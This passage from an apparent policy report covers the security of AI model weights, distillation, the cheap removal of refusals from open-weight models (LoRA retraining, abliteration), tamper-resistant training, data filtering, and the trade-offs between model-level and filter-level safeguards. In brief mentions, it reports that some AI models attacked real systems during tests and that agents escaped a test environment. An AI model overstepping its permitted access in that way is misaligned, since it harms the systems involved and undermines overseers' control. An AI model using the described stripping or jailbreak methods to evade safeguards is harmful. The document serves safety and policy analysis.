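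Other thefts have involved information about AI rather than the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a 2023 case in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned private details of its technology. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design.

The closest recent case is a pair of break-ins at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. In early October 2026, intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. On 24 October, intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the first breach exposed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts. The Taiwanese journalist 林 specifies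 in *警惕AI資安風險* (2026) that the intruders accessed incomplete model weights.

These models belonged to Fireworks' customers, and nothing made public suggests that a leading closed model was among them. The intruders may not have been after weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes the group behind the first attack as financially motivated, and 林 links the incident to criminals who resell stolen access to AI models.

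When Fireworks announced the October breach, it said it had found no unauthorised access to customers' models. It corrected this about a month later, so an early assurance that thieves took no weights may be unreliable.

No theft of a leading closed model's weights was publicly known as of early December 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because the most capable attackers often go unnoticed for years. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

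### Safety-trained or helpful-only weights

A thief who steals a model's weights does not get the safety filters around it, whether the weights are the finished, safety-trained version or a helpful-only one. With the safety-trained version, the thief would still have to remove the trained refusals to get an unrestricted model.

| | Safety-trained weights | Helpful-only weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded harmful request | The model usually refuses | The model usually complies |
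| Money | Some extra computing to remove the safety training, or none if the thief relies on jailbreaks | No extra cost |
| Skill | Someone who can retrain a very large model, or who can find jailbreaks | Someone who can run the model |
| Quality | Full ability at first, but removing the refusals may reduce it | No loss from removal, but the version may be less finished than the product |
| Delay before harmful use | Hours for a known jailbreak; longer for retraining | None |

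A thief who steals safety-trained weights can jailbreak the model much more easily than an ordinary customer can. The thief can try any number of prompts without losing an account, and no filter blocks the jailbreaks that get past the safety training. The thief can also remove the safety training, which costs very little compared with training a model from scratch.

A thief who steals an unrestricted model has no refusals to remove, but this saves little money for anyone able to carry out the theft. If a criminal group has spent $1 million on getting the weights, another $10,000 to remove refusals would add 1% to its cost. A foreign state can afford that even more easily. A rival company that wants the model for programming may not care about refusals.

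Helpful-only weights would make more difference to people who got a copy from the thief than to the thief. If the thief published safety-trained weights, people with little skill would have a model that refused many of their requests until one competent person removed the refusals and published the result. This delay would give everyone else some time to prepare, though perhaps only days if many people wanted the model.

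Removing refusals can make a model less capable, as it did with Zhao and Dong's Jinx models. A thief with a helpful-only version made by the company might avoid that loss, but this version may come from an earlier snapshot and have faults of its own, as Anthropic suspects of the one for Mythos 5.1. A thief who wanted the most capable model for science or programming might do better with the finished model and a good jailbreak.

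### Whether extra variants make theft more likely

Keeping a helpful-only version could still be a mistake if it made theft easier. One of the 38 routes to theft that RAND lists is through an additional, less secure copy of the weights, and RAND warns that such a copy can defeat an otherwise comprehensive security system. Starting at SL2, it recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems.

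The effect depends mostly on where the extra copy is. Suppose a company's main store has a 2% chance of losing its weights in a given year. A helpful-only version in the same store adds almost nothing, since a thief who gets in can take both. If researchers keep it on a separate computing cluster with a 3% chance of theft, the chance of losing at least one version rises to

1 − (0.98 × 0.97) ≈ 4.9%

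and the thief who gets into the weaker cluster finds the version without refusals.

Research copies seem likely to have weaker protection. In 2025 Thiergart said weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would fail even SL2. OpenAI also had trouble finding every copy of its research model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should start by securing their internal models. But the public product runs in many data centres, often under another company's control, so a helpful-only model that stays on one well-guarded cluster may be harder to steal.

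More variants also tend to mean more people with access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the risk of research know-how leaking generally grows with the number of employees and contractors who work with it. For weights, some of RAND's experts insisted that a company must cut the number of authorised people to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impossible.

Companies can avoid much of this conflict by letting people use a model without being able to copy it. Most work with a model doesn't require access to the full weights file. A red teamer can send prompts to a helpful-only model through software that returns only text, so a company can add testers without adding people who could steal the weights. Testers could still misuse the model through that software, so the company also needs to log what they do.

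### Distillation: copying through the front door

Distillation lets a competitor copy some of a model's ability from its answers, without access to the weights. It is a partial theft, because the competitor still needs its own model, computers and engineers, and the result only approximates the original.

American companies reported large operations of this kind in February 2026. According to Just Security, Anthropic traced over 16 million exchanges with Claude to about 24,000 fake accounts, which it linked to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a company would have to compare accounts to notice the pattern. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

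In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. MeriTalk reports that it accused Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies above of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). These accusations come from competitors and a rival government, and the published totals don't show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation.

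The copy need not inherit the original's safeguards. The wrapper stays with the original company, as it does when someone steals weights. Whether the copy learns to refuse depends on the answers that the competitor collects. In the simplest form of distillation, the new model's weights θ are adjusted to make the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log p(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*; θ)

as small as possible, where *xᵢ* is a question and *yᵢ* is the original model's answer to it. If all the questions are about mathematics and programming, the sum contains no refusals of harmful requests, and nothing in it teaches the new model to refuse them. Some refusals may get in by accident, but a developer can remove many of them, as Ko and colleagues did.

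In April, Michael Kratsios, a White House official, warned that distillation can strip away guardrails (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He was referring to guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", not to safeguards against weapons.

Filters give some protection against distillation, which trains a copy on the original model's answers, but none against the theft of weights. If the filters block answers about nerve agents, those answers can't become training data. The copy may still acquire general skill in chemistry from harmless answers and combine it with whatever it learned about weapons in its own pretraining. Outsiders also can't distil a helpful-only model that a company never offers them, unless they get access to it through an employee or a contractor.

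Several companies named in the advisory publish their models' weights. If distillation has improved those models, anyone can download some of the ability that the American companies keep behind their filters.

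## Open-weight models: how much safety training survives once the weights are out

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's safety filters, just as someone who stole the weights could, even if the company publishes the filters too. Open-weight models therefore show how well safety training works on its own against people who can alter the weights, and so far it has held up badly.

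In 2023, researchers in the MATS programme reported removing the safety training from the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 70B, then the most capable open-weight model, with one graphics processor and less than $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*). They used LoRA, a way to retrain a large model with little computing power. The original refused 618 of 783 harmful requests, and the retrained version refused three. Its scores on two tests of general ability rose by about a point each, so removing the refusals did not make it less capable. The researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which is crude, but that is unlikely to explain a fall from 79% to 0.4%.

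Retraining also prevented more refusals than a simple jailbreak. On a second set of 520 requests, the original model still refused 30% to 50% when the researchers used the jailbreak, while the retrained model refused five without it.

The researchers kept their version private and asked Meta to reconsider publishing its strongest models. By then, other people had released uncensored versions of Llama 2. Most had started from the base model, which Meta had also published and which had no refusal training to remove.

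### Measuring the safety gap

A low refusal rate doesn't prove that a stripped model is dangerous, because a model can comply with a request and still know nothing useful. At FAR.AI, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore multiplied two measurements to estimate a model's effective dangerous capability:

D = K × C

K is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless but cover knowledge related to weapons, so models rarely refuse them. C is the share of openly harmful questions that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference between the stripped model and the original:

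gap = D(stripped) − D(original)

The study covered Llama-3 models with between one billion and 405 billion weights, and Qwen-2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion. Removing the safeguards hardly changed K, which on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. C was usually below 5% in the original models and as high as 95% in the stripped ones. If C rises from 5% to 95% in both of those Llama models, the gap is 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the smallest and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the largest. The gap is wider for larger models because their K is higher.

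With safeguards intact, D stayed below 0.05 for most of the Llama models, whatever their size. A developer that tests only the finished model could therefore conclude that a very large model is no more dangerous than a small one. Few developers publish results from any other kind of test. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing before release what harmful capabilities malicious retraining could bring out.

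The real gap may grow faster than these figures suggest. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so the smallest Llama's 55% may reflect little real knowledge. But Dombrowski and colleagues warn that D could overstate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. They also studied only two model families, and one model, Llama-3.3 70B, complied much more often than the others even before they removed its safeguards.

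How much quality a model loses when its safety training is removed depends on the method. Retraining usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. A second method, which edits the weights without training, had almost no effect on quality.

### The market in stripped models

The second method, known as abliteration, has since become popular. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Free tools can now abliterate a model in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this once required a senior data scientist, but anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it.

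A $400 laptop can run only small models, which contain the least knowledge. The 6,000 listings probably include many versions of the same few models, and they don't show how many people use those models.

NPR's evidence of misuse is anecdotal, because the models run on users' own computers. Several people said they had used abliterated models to make pornography, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. Samuel Hunter, of a US counterterrorism research centre, worries most about models that cheerfully encourage a violent user. He and Schwartz also see legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and simulating terrorist attacks for the police.

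Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one of the free tools, compares AI to a search engine and objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. He also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. Davidson and colleagues worry similarly about exclusive access. But removing safety training from open models helps less than Weidmann suggests, because it doesn't give the public access to the stronger models that companies keep to themselves.

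At the end of August 2026, a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration launched a version of GLM-5.3 without the usual refusals. The Chinese developer Z.ai had released the original as an open-weight model that month. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the startup advertises its version for offensive hacking, red teaming and testing agents, which it calls work "other models refuse to do". The product seems to be aimed at developers annoyed by refusals, especially from Claude Fable 5. A spokesperson said the company's models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company also says the model's reasoning and coding are unchanged, which is plausible given FAR.AI's results for the same kind of method.

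Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the launch a "nightmare scenario" and expects a grey market in jailbroken models to follow. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations finds it alarming that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. No federal rule requires particular safeguards, and the voluntary government checks the Trump administration introduced in August exempt open-source models.

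The critics are right about the lack of rules, but stopping this one company would achieve little while anyone can download GLM-5.3 and remove its safety training. The company mainly saves its customers from having to do this themselves. Some customers presumably have a reasonable complaint about safety filters, since Anthropic conceded that Fable 5's filters blocked too much harmless work.

### Why refusals come out so easily

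Refusals are easy to remove because safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites studies by Jain and colleagues, who argue that safety training often adds a layer of behaviour on top of a model's abilities without removing them. They call this layer a "wrapper", but it is part of the weights, unlike a filter or an account check.

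FAR.AI's results support this view, since the stripped models scored about the same on WMDP as the originals. If safety training had erased knowledge, removing the refusals wouldn't have restored it. Abliteration relies on a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on a single pattern in a model's internal activity. Disabling that pattern can leave nearly everything else intact, which would explain why the method does so little damage.

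People can even weaken refusals by accident. Businesses often retrain open models on their own documents for a particular job, and this can make the models more willing to answer harmful requests even if the documents are harmless.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested how general the weakness is by subjecting 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion weights to nine kinds of malicious and accidental tampering. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that has lost its abilities is little use to an attacker. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. Two larger models did no better in a smaller experiment, with scores of up to 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for a 70-billion-weight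 Llama.

Hossain and colleagues also compared base models with their finished versions after the attacks. The finished Qwen3 models were consistently less harmful than their bases, but only slightly. The worst score was 0.85 for the finished 4B model and 0.89 for its base. The finished Llama-3 models were usually more harmful than their bases, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied. If ordinary safety training gave lasting resistance, the finished versions should have been consistently less harmful in both families.

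### Training that resists tampering

Researchers have tried two main ways of changing a model after pretraining to make its safety last. Unlearning uses extra training to erase or scramble what the model knows about a dangerous subject. Tamper-resistant training often simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the model so that such retraining achieves less.

Researchers usually measure these defences by how many steps of further training a model withstands, where each step adjusts the weights after a small batch of examples. The inventors often report thousands of steps or more, but according to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences withstand only several hundred when other researchers attack them. An attacker can choose settings that the inventors didn't try, and small changes in those settings can make a large difference.

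*TamperBench* included five versions of Llama-3 8B whose developers had already added defences. TAR had the largest effect, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the TAR model got only about 18% on the test of general knowledge, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, so few people would want to use it. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

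Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. Four defences changed the average score under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. Two others reduced the Llama models' general knowledge scores to 7–9%, about what guessing would achieve, and the models still became harmful after tampering.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps with only 2% harmful data. After careful tuning, one of them cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, though only to 0.41 on another. Such a defence might protect a business that retrains a model carelessly, but it would do little against someone who wants to remove the safeguards, because they can run a stronger attack.

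### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a classifier late in training to keep flagged documents it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

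They then retrained the models on scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining. In a second test, retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, but the filtered models learned nothing about biological threats from it. Circuit breaking had evidently left the knowledge in a hidden form, whereas the filtered models had little to recover.

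Ten thousand steps is limited protection, because the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would probably cost little more than $100 to rent. An attacker who got that far could easily afford to continue. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that finding good training material would be harder. The WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, even though they contain only harmless substitutes for dangerous information. Casper and colleagues are less sure that a shortage of material would be a serious obstacle. Filtering also gives little protection if a comparable unfiltered model is available, since an attacker can use that one instead.

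A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt, so a model that can search the web might make up for much of what the filter removed. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts this way, but not after they were retrained. None of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplied information.

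How much this weakness matters depends on how easy the information is to find. If a simple search finds it, the user could have found it without the model. But human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models. The weakness could even be useful in a closed model, because a company could leave sensitive biology out of the weights and give only trusted users a database that supplies it.

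O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on documents containing false information about biological threats, hoping to make them resist retraining even better. This often raised the filtered models' test scores instead. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well on multiple-choice questions.

### Finer filters and active suppression

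Removing whole documents wastes useful text and can miss a dangerous passage in an otherwise harmless article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They expressed the effect as a ratio:

slowdown = (computing used to train the filtered model) ÷ (computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well)

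Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, needed about 7,000 times as much training as an unfiltered model to become equally good at medical text, compared with about 30 times when they removed whole documents. The filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models. Under hostile retraining, filtering was about ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method.

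Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, although some researchers had feared that a model ignorant of a subject couldn't learn which questions about it to refuse. A developer can therefore use filtering and safety training together.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used some of the removed text to train against medical knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker would need to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

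| Method | Tokens needed, model with 113 million weights | Tokens needed, model with 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression during pretraining multiplied the attacker's work by three in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest, while unlearning after pretraining increased it by less than half at either size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model, and a few hundred research papers would supply that much text.

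Glarou and Jaggi define recovery differently from *Deep Ignorance*, so their numbers don't necessarily contradict its 300 million tokens. They stopped counting tokens when a model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. A model can make a lot of progress on that by picking up the articles' vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer questions, which takes more specific knowledge. At the end of Glarou and Jaggi's attack, the largest suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered model, although it had caught up on medical text well before then. Comparing tamper-resistance figures therefore requires checking what the attacker was trying to recover.

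*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another method, which trains a model to store knowledge of a sensitive subject in designated weights that the developer can then remove. In tests that included removing biology learned from Wikipedia, this method preserved more general ability than filtering did for the same loss of the target knowledge. It also resisted hostile retraining, unlike traditional unlearning, though it made training less efficient. In principle, a company could use one training run to produce a full version for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else, but it would then need to protect the full version from theft.

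None of this has made a leading open model reliably safe. The experiments used small models and harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and that filtering out niche scientific topics has worked less well than filtering out whole fields. They also find that developers rarely disclose in their model reports how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt works and another fails.

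Filtering also controls a model's behaviour much less well than its knowledge. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no precise facts to be abusive or comply with a harmful request, whereas detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents that a developer can remove. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter because removing what attackers need would also make the model worse at finding and fixing security flaws.

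## Weights or wrapper: the arguments on each side

Experiments on open models show safety training at its weakest, because the attacker has a copy of the weights. Most people who use a leading closed model reach it only through the company's servers, where the wrapper has usually been harder to get past than the model's own refusals. Whether a company should put more effort into safety training or the wrapper depends partly on whether it is preparing for attackers who have the weights or attackers who don't, but the two sides also disagree about what a safeguard can do at all.

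### The case for the wrapper

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an early case for looking beyond the weights. They compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things, and argue that harm depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline with a link in it. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the criminal never has to give the model, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

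Disinformation has the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading stories contributed far more to vaccine hesitancy than false ones. A propagandist could ask even an honest model for accurate news summaries and add misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, and often outside the AI company. Email scanners and lists of dangerous sites stop phishing no matter who wrote the message. A company can also review hundreds of queries from one account, sometimes with evidence from a real attack, and learn much more than it could from any single request. They repeated the argument about context in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

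This argument, though, supports account monitoring and email scanners much better than it supports the classifiers on which companies now spend so much effort, because a filter that checks the phishing email has no access to the web page either. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that defences outside AI companies impose large costs on the rest of society, while developers keep the profits.

A model can refuse some requests without knowing much about the user. Working instructions for a nerve agent, for example, are dangerous in almost anyone's hands. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which they want models to refuse. They don't make one for biological weapons, because they thought in 2024 that the information was easy to find and that the laboratory work was the hard part. Their reasoning is less reassuring now that Anthropic has reported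 significant uplift compared with using the internet in a small trial on chemical weapons.

Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, the blogger jsnover argues for the system side, imagining one that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". It can't do anything else, however intelligent the model inside it is. This is true, but companies sell models to write software and use the internet, and OpenAI's agents got out of the test environment that should have confined them.

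Speed is a more practical advantage of the wrapper. Anthropic had a new filter on Fable 5 within three weeks of the export order. The company can also give a vetted biologist looser filters than the public without changing the weights. Retraining a large model usually takes longer and may change how it behaves on unrelated requests. But a company can weaken a filter as quickly as it can improve one, and may do so by accident, as Anthropic did on its contractor platforms.

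Supporters of the wrapper also point out that a separate filter leaves the model's other abilities intact. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, describe this division of labour as attractive because the model can stay broadly capable while the company updates the filter. Training safety into the model can reduce those abilities. One defence against tampering, for instance, cut a small Llama model's score on a general knowledge test by more than half.

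Users may notice little difference, because a filter's false positives can block access to those preserved abilities, as biologists found when Fable 5 launched.

### The case for the weights

A safeguard in the weights is present wherever the model runs, whether on a contractor's platform, in a customer's data centre or on a thief's computer, and nobody has to remember to connect it. The safety training in the weights still applied to Anthropic's contractors during the eleven months when the biological filters were off.

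However, anyone who holds the weights can also alter them, and removing refusals from an open model now takes a few minutes. Safety training therefore lasts best when users can't access the weights. In most of those cases the company could also run a filter, so safety training adds protection mainly when the company makes a mistake. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data should last longer, but the published successes are with small models.

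The second argument is that safety training still applies when a company turns its filters off, as it often must to test a model's abilities. The 2026 incidents complicate this argument, because GPT-5.6 Sol and several Claude models attacked real systems during tests even though their safety training was intact. Safety training also isn't always present, since companies make helpful-only models to get rid of refusals.

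Those incidents also support a third argument, that only training can shape what a model sets out to do on its own initiative. A filter that looks for harmful requests won't catch an agent that goes beyond a harmless one. Training can make a large difference here, and apparently did when two newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation of its worst incident. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their essay mainly to misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents.

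But training also seems to produce some of this behaviour, and a company can't confirm that it has gone by inspecting the weights. A wrapper can also control actions as well as words. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail for agents that predicts where an action will lead and replaces it if necessary. The same guardrail can protect several models, and building it doesn't require access to their weights.

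Replacing the action matters because blocking it can be dangerous. If an AI is driving a car towards an obstacle and a filter rejects its steering command, the car hits the obstacle. Pandya and colleagues borrow their solution from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines within safe limits. They define a margin ℓ, which measures how far the current situation is from failure and falls below zero when failure occurs. The safety value of a situation is

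V = max over possible policies of (lowest ℓ at any later time)

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. If V is zero or more, some policy avoids failure. If V is negative, it is already too late, so the guardrail has to act before then.

Suppose a shopping agent must leave its user at least $2,000 for living costs. The account holds $3,000, and the agent is about to place a $900 order. That would leave $2,100, a margin of $100, so a simple check would allow it. But if the order also commits the user to a $200 fee next week, the margin will fall to −$100 whatever the agent does afterwards. A guardrail that predicts this should stop the order now and choose another action.

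Pandya and colleagues' guardrails predicted trouble more reliably than ones trained on labelled text in simulated driving, shopping and driver assistance, without making the agents worse at their tasks. These settings are favourable because a collision or an empty bank account is easy to define. It would be much harder to define when a model has helped someone towards a weapon.

### How much two layers stop

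A company that runs its own model can use both safeguards. Suppose safety training misses 5% of harmful requests and a filter misses 1%. The share that gets past both is

0.05 × (the filter's miss rate on requests that safety training missed)

If the filter and the safety training make their mistakes independently, the filter misses 1% of the harmful requests that get past the safety training, so 0.05% of all harmful requests, or 50 in every 100,000, get past both. If every request that gets past the filter also gets past the safety training, the share is 1%, or 1,000 in every 100,000, and the safety training adds no protection while the filter is running.

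Real systems probably fall between these figures. An unusual phrasing may confuse both layers, and an attacker can deliberately search for one by revising a prompt until it gets past both. A company therefore can't judge how safe the combination is from the layers' separate miss rates and has to test them together.

If someone steals the weights, the filter's miss rate becomes 100%, and the share let through rises to 5%, which is 100 times the figure for independent errors and five times the figure for fully overlapping ones. The table also includes a helpful-only model, on the simplifying assumption that it never refuses.

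| Model | Filter running | Filter off, or weights stolen | Weights stolen and refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | 0.05% to 1% let through | 5% | Close to 100% |
| Helpful-only | 1% | 100% | 100% |

If the filter is off for 1% of traffic and errors are otherwise independent, the average share let through by the safety-trained model doubles, from 0.05% to about 0.1%. That 1% of traffic then accounts for half of all the failures.

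The same arithmetic shows why a company may undervalue safety training. Cutting the training's miss rate from 5% to 2% stops 3,000 more requests in every 100,000 when the filter is off, but only 30 more when it is running. A company that tests only the finished product, with the filter running, will measure only the smaller improvement.

### Safe completions

Some researchers have tried to adapt each layer to the other, or to give one layer the strengths of the other. With safe completions, OpenAI trains the model itself to judge the answer, as output filters already do, instead of guessing at the user's intentions.

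Ordinary refusal training focuses on the request, and this easily goes wrong. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes giving OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same information about setting off a firework compound from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

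For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward used in reinforcement learning. One model scores the answer's helpfulness, *h*, and another scores its safety, *s*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

A full set of dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the working details might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, because warnings and safer alternatives also count towards helpfulness. The model therefore learns to give general explanations. But an answer that goes slightly too far, scoring 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, would get a higher reward of 0.7. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on how severely the safety scorer penalizes borderline answers.

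To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one using safe completions and the other refusals, and gave both about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, though slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were more helpful by over a point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version in 30%.

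Among GPT-5's answers that broke the safety rules on questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. But the two models differ in many other ways, and in the controlled comparison, safe completions made answers about biology more helpful but no safer than refusal training did.

The method answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, since it doesn't matter who is asking if the answer would be harmless to give to anyone. It doesn't help with the phishing email, because the answer is an ordinary email whose harm depends on how it is used. The prompts also came from ordinary use, so the results provide little evidence about how the method would fare against determined jailbreakers.

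### Boundary Guidance

Ball and Haupt take the filter as given and ask how to train a model to work with it. They argue that rewarding the model for getting blocked less often teaches it to write answers just below the filter's cutoff, where small errors lead the filter both to block harmless answers and to pass harmful ones.

Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards the model for staying away from the cutoff on either side. The filter gives each answer a score *t* between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe) and blocks anything at 0.5 or above. The reward is

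R = *u* + |*t* − 0.5|

where *u* is another model's rating of how useful the answer is. A harmless answer with a filter score of 0.45 earns only 0.05 from the second term. If the model rewrites it so that the score falls to 0.05, it earns 0.45. A flagrantly harmful answer that scores 0.95 also earns 0.45, since the filter will almost certainly block it.

Ball and Haupt trained four small open models this way, using Llama Guard 2 as the filter. They then used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers that passed the filter, and counted blocked answers as harmless but unhelpful. A lower harm score means less harmful answers.

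| Model | Harm before | Harm after | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | Not significant |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | Not significant |

The gains depend on a reasonably good filter. In a variant that rewarded only distance from the cutoff, pairing the 7B model with the smaller filter ShieldGemma cut the model's harm score from 0.46 to 0.11, but helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. The same variant made the smallest model refuse nearly everything. Ball and Haupt also warn that if a filter is confidently wrong about some kind of harm, the method could make the model produce more of it.

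In another experiment, they rewarded the model for giving more openly harmful answers to requests that looked harmful, which should have made those answers easier for the filter to catch. But the 14B model's harm score rose from 0.14 to 0.27. The models seemed to refuse less, and the filter didn't catch everything.

The standard reward carries a milder form of this risk, because it scores a flagrant answer as highly as a safe one. Ball and Haupt measured each model together with its filter, so their results don't show how the trained model behaves alone. If some of the improvement comes from answers that are easier to block, a stolen copy run without the filter could be more harmful than the model was before this training. A company that used Boundary Guidance would also need to test the model with the filter off.

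### Detection from internal activity

A probe is a filter that reads the model's internal activity, so it combines weights and wrapper in a different way. Khatri and colleagues argue that access to this activity gives the defender an advantage, because an outside attacker can see only prompts and answers.

Khatri and colleagues' probe has 12.6 million weights, compared with seven billion for the filter WildGuard. On one set of test prompts, the probe scored 82.7 and WildGuard 84.4. On another, the probe scored 83.5 and WildGuard 81.9. A larger filter, BeaverDam, did clearly better on the first set, with 89.9. The probe is competitive for its size, though the researchers took the other filters' scores from earlier papers and tested only one underlying model.

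A probe could also be useful on a helpful-only model, which may still represent a request as harmful even though it no longer refuses. But a probe can detect only what the model represents. A jailbreak that makes a dangerous request look innocent inside the model might defeat both the refusal and the probe, in which case two layers would be little better than one. That is one reason to pair a probe with a separate classifier, as Anthropic does.

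### The Pentagon contracts

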